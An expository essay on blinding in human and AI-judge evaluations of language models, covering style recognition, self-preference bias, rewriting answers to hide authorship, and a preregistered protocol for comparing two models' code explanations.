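*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly knowing the outcome can influence a participant's guess about their treatment. Women who were trying to conceive had either a minor procedure on the lining of the womb or a sham version of it. The researchers randomly assigned them to guess, either in the first two weeks or after three months, which one they had received. The late guessers knew by then whether they were pregnant. Among those who had received the real procedure, all nine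 pregnant women guessed correctly, compared with 29 of the 57 who were not pregnant. Among the late guessers who had received the sham, five of the eight pregnant women thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 15 of the other 62. Yet the trials found no evidence that the procedure affected the chance of pregnancy.

Trial researchers deal with this by asking patients early, before they know the result, and by asking for their reasons. Lensen and colleagues found an index of 0.60 among early guessers who had received the real procedure, so pregnancy can't have been the main clue. Pain is a better explanation, because among all the women who received the real procedure, including late guessers, 83 per cent of those with above-average pain guessed correctly, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. In the microdosing study, 55 per cent of participants named bodily sensations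 as their main clue and 23 per cent named psychological benefits, which suggests malicious unblinding.

Evaluators see an answer's style and quality at the same time, so the tester can't ask them to guess which model wrote it before its quality can influence the guess. But the tester can ask for the reason behind a guess. "It began with 'Certainly!'" suggests that the evaluator recognised a style, while "it was the better answer" suggests that the preference came first. The tester can also have a separate group guess which model wrote each answer without choosing a favourite. This keeps the question away from the evaluators who choose, who may start looking for clues if they expect it.

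### Splitting the votes by guess

Votes from people who recognised the models may be suspect, so it seems natural to count the others separately. *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* similarly analysed patients' results by treatment guess. If model A wins by as much among voters who said "don't know" as among those who guessed correctly, recognition probably made little difference.

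The opposite result is harder to interpret. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer A's answer, nobody recognises either style, and everyone believes A is the better model. They all guess that the answer they preferred came from A, so 60 guess correctly and 40 incorrectly. Everyone who guessed correctly voted for A, and everyone who guessed incorrectly voted for B. It looks as if people voted for the model they thought was better, but they guessed the model only after choosing an answer. Correcting for guesses would remove a real preference, and the microdosing study warns that its adjustment method can produce false negatives in this way. Splitting the votes by guess also leaves small groups, such as the 15 wrong guessers in the first example.

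A tester can instead recruit evaluators who don't know the models. They can't vote out of loyalty to a style they have never seen, although they may learn it if they judge many answers and see the names after each one. However, they may want different things from a model than its regular users do. A panel of people who had never used GPT-4o could show whether newcomers preferred it, but not whether its devoted users had lost something they valued. This remedy is easier with AI judges, and *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* recommends keeping the model under evaluation off the panel and taking a majority vote of several judges.

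### Rewriting both answers

If style reveals which model wrote an answer, another model can rewrite all the answers in one style. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this hides the source. The researchers collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models of different families and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

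| Text | Author named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 81.4% |
| Opening and closing words and formatting removed | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation removed as well | 67.0% |
| Original answer fully paraphrased | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped of all the above | 55.9% |

Even the harshest treatment, which leaves text nobody would want to read, didn't hide which model wrote it. For two closely related models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the same treatment lowered accuracy from 62 to 55 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Rewriting therefore comes closer to hiding the author when the models were already hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues found that their classifier still worked after paraphrasing and translation. Summarising hid the author better, lowering accuracy to 58 per cent among five models, but it also discards part of the answer.

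These classifiers learned from labelled examples. A person who knows Claude's ordinary style hasn't had that kind of practice with paraphrased Claude text, so paraphrasing may hide the source better from people than from the classifiers.

Two experiments measured the effect on self-preference, and their results seem to conflict. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons a judge awarded to its own answers, minus the share that other strong models awarded to those same answers. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B with the attractive style, and from 2.0 to 1.2 points for a large Qwen model with the humorous style. With 500 questions, the second drop is a change of only four verdicts.

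*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* focused on cases where the judge's own answer to a reading question was wrong and a rival's was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge choose the rival's correct answer more often. Mistral Small did so 34 per cent of the time, up from 27. But when the judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both were in its own style, it favoured its own wrong answer more than before. The paper's explanation is that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A clumsy paraphrase could also have weakened the rival's answer.

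The difference between the two experiments probably comes from who did the rewriting. Chen and Wang's group had a third model rewrite both answers, while the other experiment left one answer untouched and had the judge rewrite the other. A rewriter also adds its own style. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models that rewrote personal stories shifted measures of style by an average of 1.11 standard deviations, and telling them to preserve the writer's voice reduced the shift by only about a third. If GPT rewrites answers by GPT and Claude, evaluators may think GPT wrote both.

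### What rewriting does to the content

A paraphrase can drop a qualification or repair a muddled argument, and researchers have checked for this with varying care. Modarres and colleagues told the paraphraser to keep every fact, number and qualification, and accepted every successful rewrite that wasn't empty. Chen and Wang's group compared numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting and found that they largely overlapped. This overlap is weak evidence that the content was preserved, because a text with one wrong dose can have almost the same representation as the correct one.

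The check on the synonyms was much better. Thirty people made 2,500 blind comparisons of answers before and after the change and showed no significant preference. If the comparisons were independent, a test of that size would usually detect a 53 to 47 split. A tester can check restyled code by running it, and the same paper discarded the 2 per cent of restyled programs whose output had changed.

Rewriting can also help find the cause of a judge's mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote, in a standard format, 72 solutions by real students that an AI judge had seriously misgraded. The judge still seriously misgraded 89 per cent of them, so the students' untidy presentation was not the main reason for its errors.

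### Fixed formats and known answers

Fixing the length and format is a milder remedy. It hides the model's identity less well, since Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the model more than 90 per cent of the time when models had to be brief or write plain text. But it can remove a separate bias, because Pombal and colleagues found that judges' self-preference grew with answer length, both for code and for medical conversations. Telling the models to be brief may change what they include, while cutting their answers afterwards may remove something important.

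When a program scores answers by running tests or comparing them with a known answer, recognising the model cannot affect the score, but the program scores only what it can check. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and a short justification. An AI judge passed 66 per cent of a sample of answers, while human reviewers passed only 38 per cent. A program that compared the letter with the answer key agreed with the reviewers about the chosen option 98 per cent of the time, but with their overall verdict only 86 per cent of the time. The lower figure arose mainly because the reviewers also failed answers with a correct letter and a wrong justification, which the program did not check.

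### Where the comparison with level matching breaks down

When audio testers match levels, they can confirm with a meter that the loudness is equal, and the rest of the signal is unchanged. Matching also leaves the disputed claim intact, because people who pay $7,200 for a cable aren't paying for an extra half decibel, which they could get for free from the volume control. Rewriting a model's answers has no equivalent check, and it can remove what people like about the model.

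Drug trials have a similar remedy that does less damage. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, mentions special flavours that mask a drug's distinctive taste, which plays no part in curing the patient. But GPT-4o's tone is much of what someone who talks to it for company values, so a test that removes the tone can't show whether they are right to prefer it.

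It helps to ask whether users could adjust the feature themselves, as they can adjust the volume. If somebody dislikes a model only for its emojis and one instruction gets rid of them, a tester can reasonably remove them from both models' answers. Warmth may be harder to change with an instruction. Even where an instruction works, many people use the default version of a model, and claims about that version need to be tested on it.

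| Claim | If a third model rewrites both answers | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A's code works more often | Survives, but rewriting is unnecessary | Run the code |
| A gets more facts right | Survives if the rewrite keeps every fact | Compare with known answers |
| A has more original ideas | Mostly survives | Blind ratings of the rewritten ideas |
| A explains things more clearly | Mostly lost, because wording and order are part of the explanation | Original answers with incidental clues removed |
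| A is warmer or pleasanter to read | Lost | Original answers, with a record of guesses |
| This service is not running model A | Weakened, because style is evidence | Many unedited answers from the service and a trusted copy |

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) illustrates the third row. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea, human or AI, in about 100 plain words without jargon or invented brand names, and five trained people then rated the ideas blind. The rewriting made sense for comparing ideas, but it would have been a mistake if the claim had been that AI presents its ideas better.

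When a claim depends on style, the tester can leave the style unchanged and measure the effect of the model's name separately. Evaluators see each answer labeled with a model's name, which is false half the time. If answers win more votes when labeled "GPT-4o", whichever model wrote them, the name is influencing the votes. Chae and colleagues used false labels this way with AI judges. With human evaluators, the method requires deception, and someone who knows GPT-4o well may not believe a false label.

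### A protocol for "model A explains code better than model B"

"Better" needs a definition before the test starts. Here it means that programmers who have to change an unfamiliar function prefer A's explanation of it to B's.

The tester collects 120 functions from private code, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, and sends each one to both models with the same prompt. The tester keeps each model's first answer, so nobody can pick a favourite. A program then makes quotation marks, dashes and spacing uniform and deletes greetings and closing offers of help. It leaves the length, layout and wording alone because they are part of the explanation.

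These explanations will still contain many clues to which model wrote them. Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the author of 85 per cent of explanations, compared with 36 per cent of passages that the models had only reworded. The tester therefore recruits 120 programmers who don't regularly use either model. Each programmer gets a different function and compares the two models' explanations of it. A computer randomly places one explanation on the left and hides the key from everyone involved. Because each programmer judges only one pair, the votes are independent, nobody has time to learn the models' styles, and nobody expects the question about authorship. After choosing an explanation, the programmer guesses which one model A wrote and gives a reason. Anyone who says "don't know" must then guess, and the tester reports those guesses separately.

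The number of programmers comes from a power calculation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* gives about 114 as the number of comparisons needed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 65 per cent preference. With 120, the tester requires at least 72 votes for A, which would happen with probability 0.018 if programmers had no preference. If they prefer A 65 per cent of the time, it has an 89 per cent chance of reaching 72. At 60 per cent, the chance is only 54 per cent, so detecting a preference that slight reliably requires a larger test.

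As a control, another 30 programmers compare a model's explanation with a copy that contains one false statement about what the function returns. At least 20 must choose the correct version. If each programmer has an 80 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the group will reach that number 97 times in 100. If fewer than 20 choose correctly, the programmers were probably not reading closely enough for the main vote to be a useful guide to the quality of the explanations.

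The tester publishes these rules before collecting any votes:

| Votes for A | Blinding index | Conclusion if the control succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 72 or more | Below 0.2 | The result supports the claim |
| 72 or more | 0.2 or higher | Programmers chose A, but recognition may have helped, so a second test follows |
| 49 to 71 | Any | The result doesn't support the claim, though a slight preference remains possible |
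| 48 or fewer | Any | The result counts against the claim, with the same caution about a high index |

A test can meet the cut-off of 0.2 and still be biased. Suppose the models are evenly matched, 20 per cent of the programmers recognise A, and 30 per cent of those vote for it because of its name. A's expected share is then 53 per cent, and its chance of reaching 72 votes rises from about 2 per cent to about 7 per cent. If everyone who recognised A voted for it because of its name, the chance would be more than half. This is another reason to choose programmers with no attachment to either model.

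The second test measures understanding instead of preference. New programmers each read one function with an explanation from either A or B, then predict what the function will return for a given input. A program checks the prediction, so a programmer who recognises A can't raise its score by voting for it. If 75 per cent of A's readers and 60 per cent of B's would predict correctly, the tester needs about 150 readers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
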